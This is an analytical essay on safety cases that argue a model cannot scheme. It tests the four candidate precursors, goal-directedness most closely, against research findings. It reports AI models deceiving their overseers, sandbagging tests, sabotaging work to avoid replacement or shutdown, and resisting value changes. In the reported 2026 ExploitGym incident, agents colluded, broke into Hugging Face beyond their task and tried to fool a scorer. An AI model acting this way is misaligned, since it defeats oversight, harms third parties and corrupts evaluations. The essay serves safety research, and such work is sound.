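# Which precursor of scheming should an inability argument rest on?

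## Arguments that a model cannot scheme, and what they ask of a precursor

In AI safety research, an AI system is said to scheme when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The systems studied are mostly large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text. Companies now run these models as agents that write code, search files and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A scheming model would behave well when it expected scrutiny and pursue its own goals when it did not. Scheming is therefore harder to find than an ordinary fault, because the model has a reason to mislead the people looking for it.

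One way a developer can try to show that a model is safe from scheming is to argue that it lacks a precursor, a capability or disposition that the developer claims every scheming model must have. The four main candidates are goal-directedness, situational awareness, stealth, and opaque multi-step reasoning. They differ considerably in how well they could support this argument.

In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) count a system as scheming only if it has objectives its developer did not intend, hides those objectives and perhaps its abilities from its overseers, and follows a plan of several steps, such as gathering resources or weakening oversight. A faulty system would instead react to whatever came next. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to finish sooner is misbehaving, but it is scheming only if it hides the deletion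 to serve some further aim. Earlier authors had limited the idea to a strategy that a model follows during training. Balesni and colleagues extended it to deployment, including models that pick up a hidden goal mid-task, so an argument that a model cannot scheme has to hold for as long as people use the model.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method might apply to advanced AI and notes that six industries in the United Kingdom already use it. In the paper's version, the developer names the outcomes it regards as unacceptable and argues that their probability over a set period of deployment stays below a threshold, for example 0.1%. Extending the period requires a fresh assessment. In a 2024 post on future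 safety cases, Anthropic adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which ties the argument to "a given application in a given environment". A case that holds for a chat assistant may therefore fail for the same model once it can edit its developer's code. Critics of a safety case look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt one of its steps.

An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it could not do the harmful thing even if nobody tried to stop it. Clymer and colleagues require that the model be unable to cause the unacceptable outcome even on an unmonitored server with substantial computing power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an inability case for a current model, listing capability limits and evidence that the model stays within each. Anthropic described lack of capability as probably the "cleanest" argument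 that the models of the time would not cause a catastrophe. Control and trustworthiness arguments require more, since both assume that the model could do harm if left alone. A control argument relies on monitors and restrictions to prevent that harm, while a trustworthiness argument relies on evidence that the model will reliably behave as intended.

The evidence for inability comes mostly from tests. Clymer and colleagues describe a process in which a red team (a group that plays the adversary) lists the ways the model might cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, smaller tests chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the larger plan. The developer trains the model on those tasks and, if it still fails, concludes that it lacks the ability. This training is part of elicitation, which uses prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task)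 to get the model's best performance. Without elicitation, a model that has the ability may still score poorly because the testers prompted it badly.

A worse possibility is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Testers can look for signs of it in the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, as long as the model does its reasoning there. Apollo Research is an organisation that tests models for deception. *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), its summary of the work with Balesni, reported that OpenAI's o1-preview was capable of basic scheming, but of a kind that a human could read directly in its output.

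### Three probabilities

Balesni and colleagues divide the risk into three probabilities and multiply them:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that a model can scheme, a 10% chance that it will if it can, and a 20% chance that its scheming ends in disaster. The product is 1%. If the developer then shows that the chance that the model can scheme is only 1%, the product falls to 0.02%, and it cannot exceed 1% however badly the developer has misjudged the other two figures. Arguing that a model cannot scheme is therefore attractive because the developer doesn't need to know anything about the model's goals or the quality of its own safeguards. Balesni and colleagues expect present methods to get such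 numbers badly wrong, and offer the formula only as a way to keep different arguments separate.

An argument that a model cannot scheme lowers the estimated probability that it can. Evidence of good intentions lowers the estimated probability that it will, while safeguards and a lack of destructive skill both lower the probability that scheming ends badly. Balesni and colleagues count a model as able to scheme if, given a goal and a strong incentive, it can realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it and so affects whether it succeeds, work out how to respond, and carry out that response. The model might play along and wait, evade or disable the oversight, or try to change the overseer's aims.

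Their worked example shows how a developer moves from one probability to another as arguments fail. In it, an imaginary agent prepares training data for other models inside an AI company. The developer fine-tunes the agent on half of the tests for scheming and scores it on the other half. The agent does well when its reasoning is in plain view and has some basic ability to disguise that reasoning. Since nobody will watch all of its reasoning in use, the developer has to give up the claim that the agent cannot scheme. The developer then gives up the claim that the agent could do no damage, because in a simulation the agent, when instructed to poison the data, succeeds about half the time. That leaves the developer relying on control, and after three rounds of attack and repair, monitors and human reviewers reduce the estimated chance of a successful attack to about 0.75%. These results are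 also imaginary, but they show how much work a sound inability argument would have saved the developer.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when it tries, and a propensity is what it tends to do. If a model truly lacks the ability to scheme, it lacks it whatever goals it comes to have and whatever prompts users write, but a finding that a model tends not to scheme holds only for situations that resemble the ones in the test.

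*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* shows how much a propensity can depend on the situation. Researchers at Google DeepMind saw misbehaviour in around 2–3% of simulated office and coding scenarios. In one scenario, the model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, and it sabotaged the work 6.2% of the time. The rate fell to 0.2% when the researchers removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine how it behaves). They concluded that the models did not appear coherently misaligned, but that prompts could lead them into sophisticated scheming. These conclusions are compatible because the first concerns propensity and the second concerns capability. A model that schemes when instructed to has, to that extent, the ability to scheme, so the argument from inability is already doubtful for that model.

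A low propensity to misbehave is also hard to establish by counting failures in tests. Balesni and colleagues consider a model that misbehaves in only one of every 10,000 good opportunities. A thousand test scenarios would have less than a 10% chance of catching that model at all, while a million real opportunities would lead to about a hundred attempts. Partly for this reason, they argue that evidence of alignment can support a safety case but cannot yet be its main basis.

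Google makes the same division in its own rules. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model that stays below all the capability levels the company has set counts as an acceptable risk, because it should lack the capabilities a harmful scenario requires. One of those levels concerns stealth and situational awareness, and once a model reaches it, Google can no longer rely on the argument from inability. Before releasing the model, or using it internally in a high-risk way, Google must then judge either that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that harm would require. In the September 2025 version, the levels for misalignment were exploratory, and Google tied no rule for accepting risk to them.

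### The inference and the four candidates

Write X for the precursor and t for the level of it that scheming takes. The argument then runs:

1. Scheming requires X at level t or above.
2. This model has X only below level t.
3. So this model cannot scheme.

The argument is valid, so the difficulties all lie in its first two lines. The level t needs to be chosen as carefully as X. Any current chatbot can state that it is a language model, so nearly all of them have some situational awareness, though some could have too little to plan around their overseers. If t is set too high, a model might fall short of it and still be able to scheme.

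Goal-directedness is how far a model uses its capabilities to achieve a given goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, call coherent, goal-directed behaviour a key prerequisite for pursuing unintended goals. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people train, test and deploy it, together with its ability to act on that knowledge. Stealth is the ability to pursue an aim without overseers noticing. Opaque multi-step reasoning is reasoning through several dependent steps without writing them in a form an overseer can read.

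Some candidate precursors support an inability argument better than others. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use a capability it has. This is closer to a propensity than an ability, so a low score is stronger evidence about whether a model will scheme than about whether it can. A model that cannot reason opaquely could still scheme openly in its chain of thought, and the developer would be safe only if a person or an automated monitor were reading it. Apollo Research therefore proposed in 2024 that inability to reason opaquely be one of three supports for near-future safety cases, alongside monitoring that can catch scheming in the model's output and evidence that the model could not do serious harm.

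### Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind in 2025, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six outside reviewers later spent about three months, a day a week each, going through it claim by claim. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the structure as follows:

- The top claim is that the model, in its deployment, could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.
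- One branch holds that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause such harm.
- The other branch holds that the model lacks at least one of the two.

In the inference above, X is a pair of capabilities, situational awareness and stealth, and a model that lacks either one lacks X. If later tests showed that the model was well aware of its situation, the argument could still rest on its lack of stealth. The reviewers object to treating the lack of either capability as sufficient, partly because the prompt in a deployment may give the model the awareness it lacks.

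DeepMind cites expert opinion to support its claim that scheming requires situational awareness. It sets the bar for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans by comparing models with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has kept all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be about as skilled as those few. Its evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short is the model's poor results on proxy tasks, which the reviewers thought only weakly supported conclusions about real deployment.

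The comparison with employees implies that an argument from lack of stealth is only as good as the overseers. By the usual definition, an inability argument works even if nobody tries to stop the model, but stealth matters only when there is someone to hide from. Without oversight, a clumsy model could do the same damage in the open. Barrett and colleagues noted this confusion in DeepMind's argument, which is presented as an inability argument but discusses human oversight in a way that suggests a control argument. An argument from lack of situational awareness seems at first sight to depend less on the overseers.

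The reviewers also found the scope of the case unclear. DeepMind did not say what counts as severe harm, so they defined it as losses above a billion dollars, more than a hundred deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They were also unsure whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it released the model or had meant it as research. Their appendix lists twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised against its own case. They praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. That explicitness helps in comparing precursors because it shows where the argument depends on each claim about X.

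### Four requirements

For the inference to give real assurance, four things have to be true of X.

An argument that a model cannot scheme because it lacks some precursor X works only if scheming requires X. We can test this by trying to describe a model that schemes successfully without X, and one convincing description is enough to defeat the argument. The model may also not need X itself because its surroundings provide it, as when a system prompt explains how the monitoring works. Even a sound inability argument does not cover harm that comes from something other than scheming. Balesni and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained a model to insert flaws into code under certain conditions. The model did not have to think of the plan because its trainers already had. Balesni and colleagues do not call this scheming, but they want a complete safety case to address it, for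 instance through strict security around the training data.

Testers must be able to measure X and distinguish it from related capabilities. Balesni and colleagues describe the usual procedure: map the capabilities that could lead to the harm and how they depend on each other, write tasks for each, run them, and combine the results. A capability missing from the map goes untested, and tasks that are unlike real use may give the wrong answer. A test may also measure something other than X, which is harder to notice. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a model which fails consistently may lack the skill for the task, in which case the failure is not evidence about its goal-directedness. The same problem applies to every precursor. Suppose a model fails a test of situational awareness because it handles files badly.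 The low score reflects the file handling, and the next model, with better tools, may pass without being any more aware.

An inability argument needs a precursor on which a low score is hard to fake. This is a particular problem for precursors of scheming, because a model would use several of them to fake a low score. For example, a model that knows when it is being tested can hide that knowledge by failing deliberately, and its score will look the same as that of a model that lacks the knowledge. A developer could argue that the model is incapable of sandbagging, but Balesni and colleagues point out that this would be circular when the test measures a capability that sandbagging requires. Anthropic calls the general problem recursive because, once a developer cannot rule out that a model can undermine tests, the developer also has reason to doubt the tests it would normally use for reassurance.

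Finally, Clymer and colleagues require any inability argument to show that the model will stay incapable throughout deployment, even as it learns or others modify it. DeepMind claimed that its case would hold for the immediate successors of the models it had tested, within four months. Barrett and colleagues considered that limit informal, with no measurable condition that would end it sooner. They saw a more serious problem in the developer working to increase the abilities whose absence it has offered as proof of safety, since situational awareness, planning and a grasp of what other people believe all make a model more useful.

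### How much a passed test is worth

One inequality ties these requirements together. Let "X is present" mean that the model has the precursor at level t or above at some point while it is in use. For a model that has passed the test, which here means scoring low on X:

P(harm from scheming) ≤ P(X is present despite the pass) + P(scheming causes harm without X)

If the model has X, we assume the worst case, that harm is certain. If it lacks X, we count only the chance that it does harm by scheming anyway. Poor measurement, faked scores and later training all raise the probability that the model has X despite passing the test. The chance of harm without X depends on whether scheming requires X, so no test of the model's level of X can reduce it.

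An example with illustrative numbers shows how test errors affect the calculation. Suppose the developer knows no more about each of 1,000 models than about its own, and 30% of them have X. The test wrongly clears 20% of the models that have X and correctly clears 95% of those that do not. Now suppose instead that models with X fake low scores, so that the test wrongly clears 80% of them.

| | Before the test | Cleared, 20% miss rate | Cleared, 80% miss rate |
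|---|---|---|---|
| Models with X | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Models without X | 700 | 665 | 665 |
| All models | 1,000 | 725 | 905 |
| Share with X | 30% | 8% | 27% |

Without faking, about 8% of the models that pass the test still have X. With faking, the figure is 27%, close to the 30% the developer started from, so the developer learns almost nothing from a pass. The developer couldn't detect the faking from the results of the models without X, because they pass at the same rate in both cases.

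Even 8% is far above the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable risk. To bring the share with X down to 0.1% from the same starting point, the test could miss only about one in every 450 models that have it. The bound is cautious, though, because it treats every model with X as one that schemes and succeeds. A developer could restore the other probabilities in Balesni and colleagues' formula. If a model with X had a 10% chance of scheming, and its scheming had a 10% chance of ending in disaster, the 8% would shrink to roughly 0.08%. But then most of the reassurance would come from the model's propensities and the developer's safeguards, which an inability argument is meant not to rely on.

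The result also depends on the starting figure. If later training gives X to 90% of comparable models, about 65% of those that pass the test with the 20% miss rate will have X, even though the test's miss rate hasn't changed. And if there is a 1% chance that the model causes harm by scheming without X, even a perfect test of X leaves that risk at 1%, which is ten times the example threshold.

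## Goal-directedness: how it is measured and whether a low score shows inability

Scheming requires a goal, so goal-directedness looks like the most basic of the four candidates. A developer who could show that a model pursues goals only weakly might argue that it cannot scheme. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the tests of goal-directedness measure, and researchers disagree about this.

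One approach judges goal-directedness by success, on the reasoning that an agent that keeps reaching a goal was probably aiming for it. MacDermott and colleagues formalized this idea in 2024. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate it with a mouse in a maze that contains cheese. The mouse counts as directed towards the cheese to the extent that we can predict its turns by assuming it always picks the best one for reaching the cheese. The score is lowest for a mouse that wanders at random and highest for one that always takes the uniquely best turn.

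Also in 2024, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, to tell whether a model had learned from sparse or frequent feedback. They assumed that sparse feedback produces more goal-directed models.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues object that this line of work does not separate an agent's goal-directedness from its capabilities. For example, a mouse with a poor sense of smell would score badly no matter how hard it searched.

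### Comparing effort with ability

Their own measure compares what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of the capabilities it has:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of capability − random return)

The return is the agent's total score on a task, and each term in the formula is an average over many attempts. The random return is the average for an agent that picks its actions at random. The return with full use of capability is the average for the best possible agent with the same relevant skills. A GD of 1 means the agent made full use of those skills, a GD of 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative GD means it did worse than chance. A GD above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the agent could do.

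Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and the return is the tower's height. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, so two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average. Say that the model's towers average 16.2 cm, and that with its skill at measuring blocks it could have averaged 16.8 cm. (Both figures are illustrative.) Then:

GD = (16.2 − 15.0) / (16.8 − 15.0) = 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67

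The model got two-thirds of the improvement over chance that its skills allowed.

A measure based on success would instead compare the model with a perfect builder, who would always pick the two tallest of the four blocks and average 17.0 cm. The table shows both comparisons for the model above (A) and for an imaginary weaker model (B), which measures blocks badly but fully uses the skill it has.

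| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Random return | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Actual return | 16.2 cm | 16.0 cm |
| Return with full use of capability | 16.8 cm | 16.0 cm |
| Return of a perfect builder | 17.0 cm | 17.0 cm |
| Success (share of the perfect builder's gain over chance) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GD | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A scores higher on success, but B scores higher on GD. This matters for a safety argument because B's towers are short only because it measures poorly. With a better ruler, B would build taller towers without becoming more goal-directed. A developer who took B's low success as a sign of weak goal pursuit would therefore be wrong.

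### The Blocksworld experiments

To use the formula, researchers have to determine what a model can do separately from what it does. Everitt and colleagues choose tasks that break down into smaller ones. They test the model on each small task by itself, then calculate how well it would do on the large task if it performed every part as well as it did in those tests.

In the tower task, for example, the model has to measure each block's height with an unreliable ruler, whose readings have a typical error of 10% of that height. Averaging repeated readings reduces the error. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by 0.8 cm, but the average of ten readings is typically off by only about 0.25 cm. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. Then they simulate an agent that makes errors of that size, picks the two blocks it believes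 to be tallest and stacks them. The average tower height over 10,000 simulations is the return with full use of capability.

The experiments take place in Blocksworld, a simple text-based environment in which a model gives commands to measure, lift and stack blocks. There are four composite tasks:

- In Information Gathering, the model measures the blocks and builds the tallest two-block tower it can.
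- In Cognitive Effort, it receives the exact heights and states how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- In Plan and Execute, it has to build those two towers. There is a 20% chance that the environment replaces an action with a random one, and a 20% chance that it adds a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- The Combined task is the same as Plan and Execute, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

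For the two-tower tasks, the researchers separately test whether the model can think of the possible arrangements, work out their heights, choose the best one and build an arrangement on request.

In March and April 2025, the researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used three, four and five blocks, with 30 random seeds for each task and subtask. They left out reasoning models (models trained to think at length before answering) because these kept inventing the environment's replies.

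Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, even though no puzzle had more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their apparent shortfall on the tasks that involved measuring was small enough to be noise. All the models took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then used the single readings anyway, so its towers were uneven.

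The researchers checked and found that longer inputs, which tend to make language models less accurate, did not explain the drop. The scores did not simply follow skill either. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building an arrangement when that was its only task, but it did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, so it got a lower GD score. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on Plan and Execute but still scored close to 1, because they built just as well in the large task as in the small one.

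The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This order also largely matched the results of two other tests of persistence. In one, a tower collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. The other counted how many readings a model took before settling on a height. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model, independent of the task.

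That claim is only about rank, though, and an inability argument depends on a model's level of goal-directedness. Several models scored at or near the maximum on Cognitive Effort but well below it on other tasks, so a low score on the block-measuring task would not have shown that a model makes little effort on the others. Everitt and colleagues would like results from hundreds of tasks in tens of domains before anyone treats goal-directedness as a robust quantity with predictive power.

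The researchers also tried to change the score through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement raised its performance on the tower task and discouragement lowered it, but even the encouraged model stayed far below what its measuring skill allowed. This is weak evidence that the shortfall is a fixed limit of the model, because the researchers tried only one encouraging phrase on one model. They did not fine-tune any model to persist, which would be the normal way to find out whether it could.

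Two sources of error affect the scores in opposite directions. If a model also holds back on the small tasks, the researchers will underestimate its capability and its GD will be too high, which would make a developer too cautious. If the model does not see how the small tasks fit together, its GD will be too low, and the developer may mistake confusion for lack of effort. The second error was a real possibility here, because on three of the four tasks the models needed a nudge before they reliably understood that their first arrangement might not be the best.

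### Newer measurements

All eight models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced them several times. Yet some models of that period kept to a goal for a very long time. *Technical Report* (2025) tested whether language model agents stray from an assigned goal (goal drift) in runs of more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Claude 3.5 Sonnet strayed so little that the researchers thought their environment was too simple to measure how prone such models are to drift.

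*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, is one of the few later direct measurements. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model with public weights, find its way to a goal square on a grid with walls, all of which it could see. They ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

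The model made the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It did so 100% of the time on open grids and 66.6% in mazes. Mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout. A measure based on success would rate the model as less goal-directed in mazes than on open grids, but the researchers suspected that it was pursuing the goal just as much in mazes and misreading the layout.

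To check, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations. The probe identified the contents of about 70% of the squares, and even on the largest grids it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. The researchers then judged the model's moves against the map recovered by the probe, and on average 82.5% were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the recovered one. The researchers infer that a substantial share of the failures came from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

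The 57.9% probably overstates this. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a wrong move will often look right on an inaccurate map by coincidence. In the mazes, which allow only one correct move, the figure was 37.4%, and the model made most of its mistakes there. The researchers also found that simple edits to the activations did not reliably change what the model did, so they have not shown that the model uses the information the probe reads. But their main point does not depend on the exact percentage. A model can fail at a task because it has the wrong picture of its surroundings, and an observer who sees only its moves may mistake that failure for indifference.

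### Whether anyone can read goals from behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One of their technical objections is that if a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is also following an optimal strategy for getting cheese. They acknowledge that the method of Everitt and colleagues might avoid such problems because it adjusts for what the agent is able to achieve.

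A harder problem is how precisely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, any food, or something yellow. Each description predicts different behaviour in some other maze, and no finite set of mazes rules out all but one. Adding a competing mouse makes the problem worse, because the best move for each mouse depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

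They also argue that looking inside the system does not settle the matter, because different systems can realise the same goal in completely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then used a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This result does not rule out finding goals in activations, which are much easier to interpret than raw weights, and the grid study recovered the approximate position of the goal from them. But the position of a goal square is a fact about the grid, and a model could represent it without trying to get there.

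Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a particular formal model fits a system, not a property the system has on its own. They do not think the measures are useless, but they would prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations.

A developer could accept all of this and still make some kinds of safety argument. If treating a model as though it wanted to avoid being shut down predicts what the model does, the developer has a reason to worry, whether or not the model really wants anything. But to say that a model pursues no unintended goal, the developer needs some way to rule out the possible goals, and on Rajcic and Søgaard's account there is no definite list of them. An inability argument from low goal-directedness makes this kind of negative claim, so it has the same problem.

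### Does scheming require goal-directedness?

Scheming requires goal-directedness in some sense. Alexander Meinke, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk about Apollo Research's experiments, lists what a model needs in order to scheme. It must have a goal and be able to pursue it coherently, know that its developers did not intend the goal and are monitoring it, and conclude that it should work against them. Everitt and colleagues make a related claim when they call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for an AI's using unsafe means to reach a longer-term goal. A successful schemer with no aim at all is hard to describe, because without an aim its behaviour would be a malfunction.

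Scheming takes some goal-directedness, and a model with a GD of 0.67 has some. An inability argument needs a level below which scheming is impossible, and nobody has shown where that level lies. It may be low. A model that often gives up partway is less dangerous per attempt, but it is not incapable of scheming. Suppose a scheme takes 20 steps and the model has a 90% chance of continuing at each one. It would finish about 12% of the time, so 1,000 attempts would produce about 120 completed schemes. It would finish a five-step scheme about 59% of the time.

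The score also doesn't show how effort is distributed across runs. The model in the worked example averaged 16.2 cm, which could mean it was somewhat careless every time. It could equally have made full use of its skills in two-thirds of its runs and stacked blocks at random in the rest, since two-thirds of 16.8 plus one-third of 15.0 is also 16.2. The GD is 0.67 in both cases, but in the second the model pursues its goal with full effort most of the time, which is what matters for a safety case.

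### Why a low score is not an inability

Goal-directedness is a propensity, so a low score means that the model had the relevant skills but did not fully use them, which is close to the opposite of an inability. If a different prompt or task in deployment drew more effort from the model, it would already have the skills.

Balesni and colleagues' definition of scheming ability takes the goal as given, so evidence that a model would not have pursued a goal by itself has no bearing on whether it can scheme in this sense. Apollo's experiments also supply the goal. Meinke explains that scheming is very hard to observe once all its requirements are in place, so the researchers put the goal and the situational awareness into the model's context and tested whether it concluded by itself that it should scheme.

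In one test, researchers told models to put public transport ahead of other traffic, then let them come across a memo showing that the developers wanted something else and would shut down a model that disobeyed. The test measures whether a model then acts against its monitoring, and Claude 3 Opus sometimes did. When the researchers later asked models about their actions, OpenAI's o1 kept up the deception in more than 85% of cases. These results don't show how goal-directed the models would have been without the instruction. But a user can write such an instruction in a sentence, so a developer cannot assume that models won't receive one.

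*SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, similarly separates the two questions. It measures the propensity to scheme by what agents do voluntarily, and the capability by what they manage to do with guidance from the researchers. Low goal-directedness might affect the propensity result but would affect the capability result much less.

Coherence, meaning keeping track of an aim over many steps, is the part of goal pursuit that is an ability. A model needs it to carry out a long scheme, so a model that lost track of its aim after a few steps, however hard anyone tried to help it, would be unable to carry one out. A test of coherence would look for the longest task the model can sustain after training and encouragement, while GD measures how much of its skill the model chooses to apply. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that some 2024 models were already too coherent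 to support an inability argument on this basis.

### Assigned goals and acquired goals

Scheming serves goals that the developer did not intend. Goal-directedness (GD) measures only effort towards the goal that the researchers wrote in the prompt, as Everitt and colleagues state explicitly.

A low score may even result from another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could conflict directly with stacking blocks precisely. A model that stops after one reading might be putting little effort into the tower or trying hard to be brief, and its score would be the same either way. If a model had acquired a hidden goal that its developer would object to, and that goal drew effort away from the assigned task, its GD on that task would fall and the model would look safer on this measure.

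The grid study contains a small example of a tendency that did not come from the prompt. In some grids the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time. In that experiment it reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the prompt's instruction did not always override this association. Walking towards keys is very different from having a hidden agenda, but it shows that training can leave tendencies that compete with an assigned goal, and a test of that goal would record them only as poor performance.

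There is also some evidence that models acquire goals with more at stake. Meinke mentions that Apollo saw a version of Claude Sonnet scheme in pursuit of intrinsic goals, meaning goals that the prompt had not supplied. The goal drift study cites earlier experiments in which models tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. The study itself measured only drift from assigned goals, and it recommends testing whether the results carry over to intrinsic ones. Until someone runs that test, a developer has little basis for assuming that a model that pursues its users' goals weakly would pursue its own just as weakly.

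### The Hugging Face incident

Evidence about persistence on a much larger scale came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those went on to take part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. Most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

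Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit did not give them a way in. The test's designers had not intended this, but they estimate that it affects 30–40% of the target programs. The agents kept working for several days, sharing out tasks and looking for a way to make the automated scorer record a pass. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their task. By contrast, little more than a year earlier, Gemini 1.5 Pro had not made the effort to measure a block twice.

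The GD formula gives no sensible answer for these agents if the return is an honest solution to an impossible task. An agent that makes full use of its capability earns nothing, and so does a random agent, so the denominator is zero, as in the maze without cheese. If the return is a pass from the scorer by whatever means, the agents' behaviour looks strongly directed towards it. These two descriptions of the goal would have been almost interchangeable on a task with an honest solution, and they differ here only because there was none. Rajcic and Søgaard's question of how precisely to describe a goal therefore matters in practice, because the answer can determine whether an agent looks goal-directed.

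Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. If someone had scored their effort towards the assigned task at that moment, the score would have been low, even though they were working hard towards an aim they had picked up from other agents' messages. The sacrifice was sometimes small, since the organisers looked for volunteers with little of their budget left, and some volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances. Even so, the example shows that an agent can drop the goal in its prompt and take up another without becoming less persistent.

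METR's account has limits as evidence about models in general. The investigators studied only the agents that used the message board, a small fraction of those OpenAI had launched, so their figures do not show how often an agent behaves like this. They relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts and caught those agents making mistakes. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, although one researcher told them that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Whether this was scheming is also debatable, because in the cases METR saw, the agents that considered tampering with their records were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. These limits do little to help the inability argument, which depends on the model being unable to sustain the pursuit of an unintended goal. A few clear cases are enough to refute that for the models concerned.

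### What it would take to repair the argument

A developer could try to replace the score on one kind of task with a ceiling on all of them. For every goal g that the model might come to have, and every prompt p that it might receive, the claim would be:

GD(g, p) < t

where t is the level of goal-directedness that scheming takes. This would answer the objection that a model can be careless on one task and persistent on another. It would also cover acquired goals, provided that g ranges over them as well as over the goals that users assign.

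Testing cannot easily support such a claim. The highest score in any set of tests is only a lower bound on the true maximum. The developer would need a reason to think that the goals and prompts it left out are no more motivating than those it tried, and the Blocksworld experiments show that a few encouraging words can make a difference. The score would also have to describe the model's most determined runs, not its average. The formula requires a return for each goal, which researchers cannot write down for a goal they don't know about. They could train a known goal into a copy of the model and measure how persistently the copy pursues it, though a model might be more or less persistent with a goal that arose by itself.

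The developer could also try elicitation by fine-tuning a copy of the model to be as persistent as possible on a wide range of tasks. If the copy still abandoned its goals early, that would be evidence that the model cannot sustain them. This would be a proper inability argument, although the model might be giving up on purpose, and later training might make it more persistent. However, the argument would rest on the model's lack of coherence over long tasks, not on the original model's low GD.

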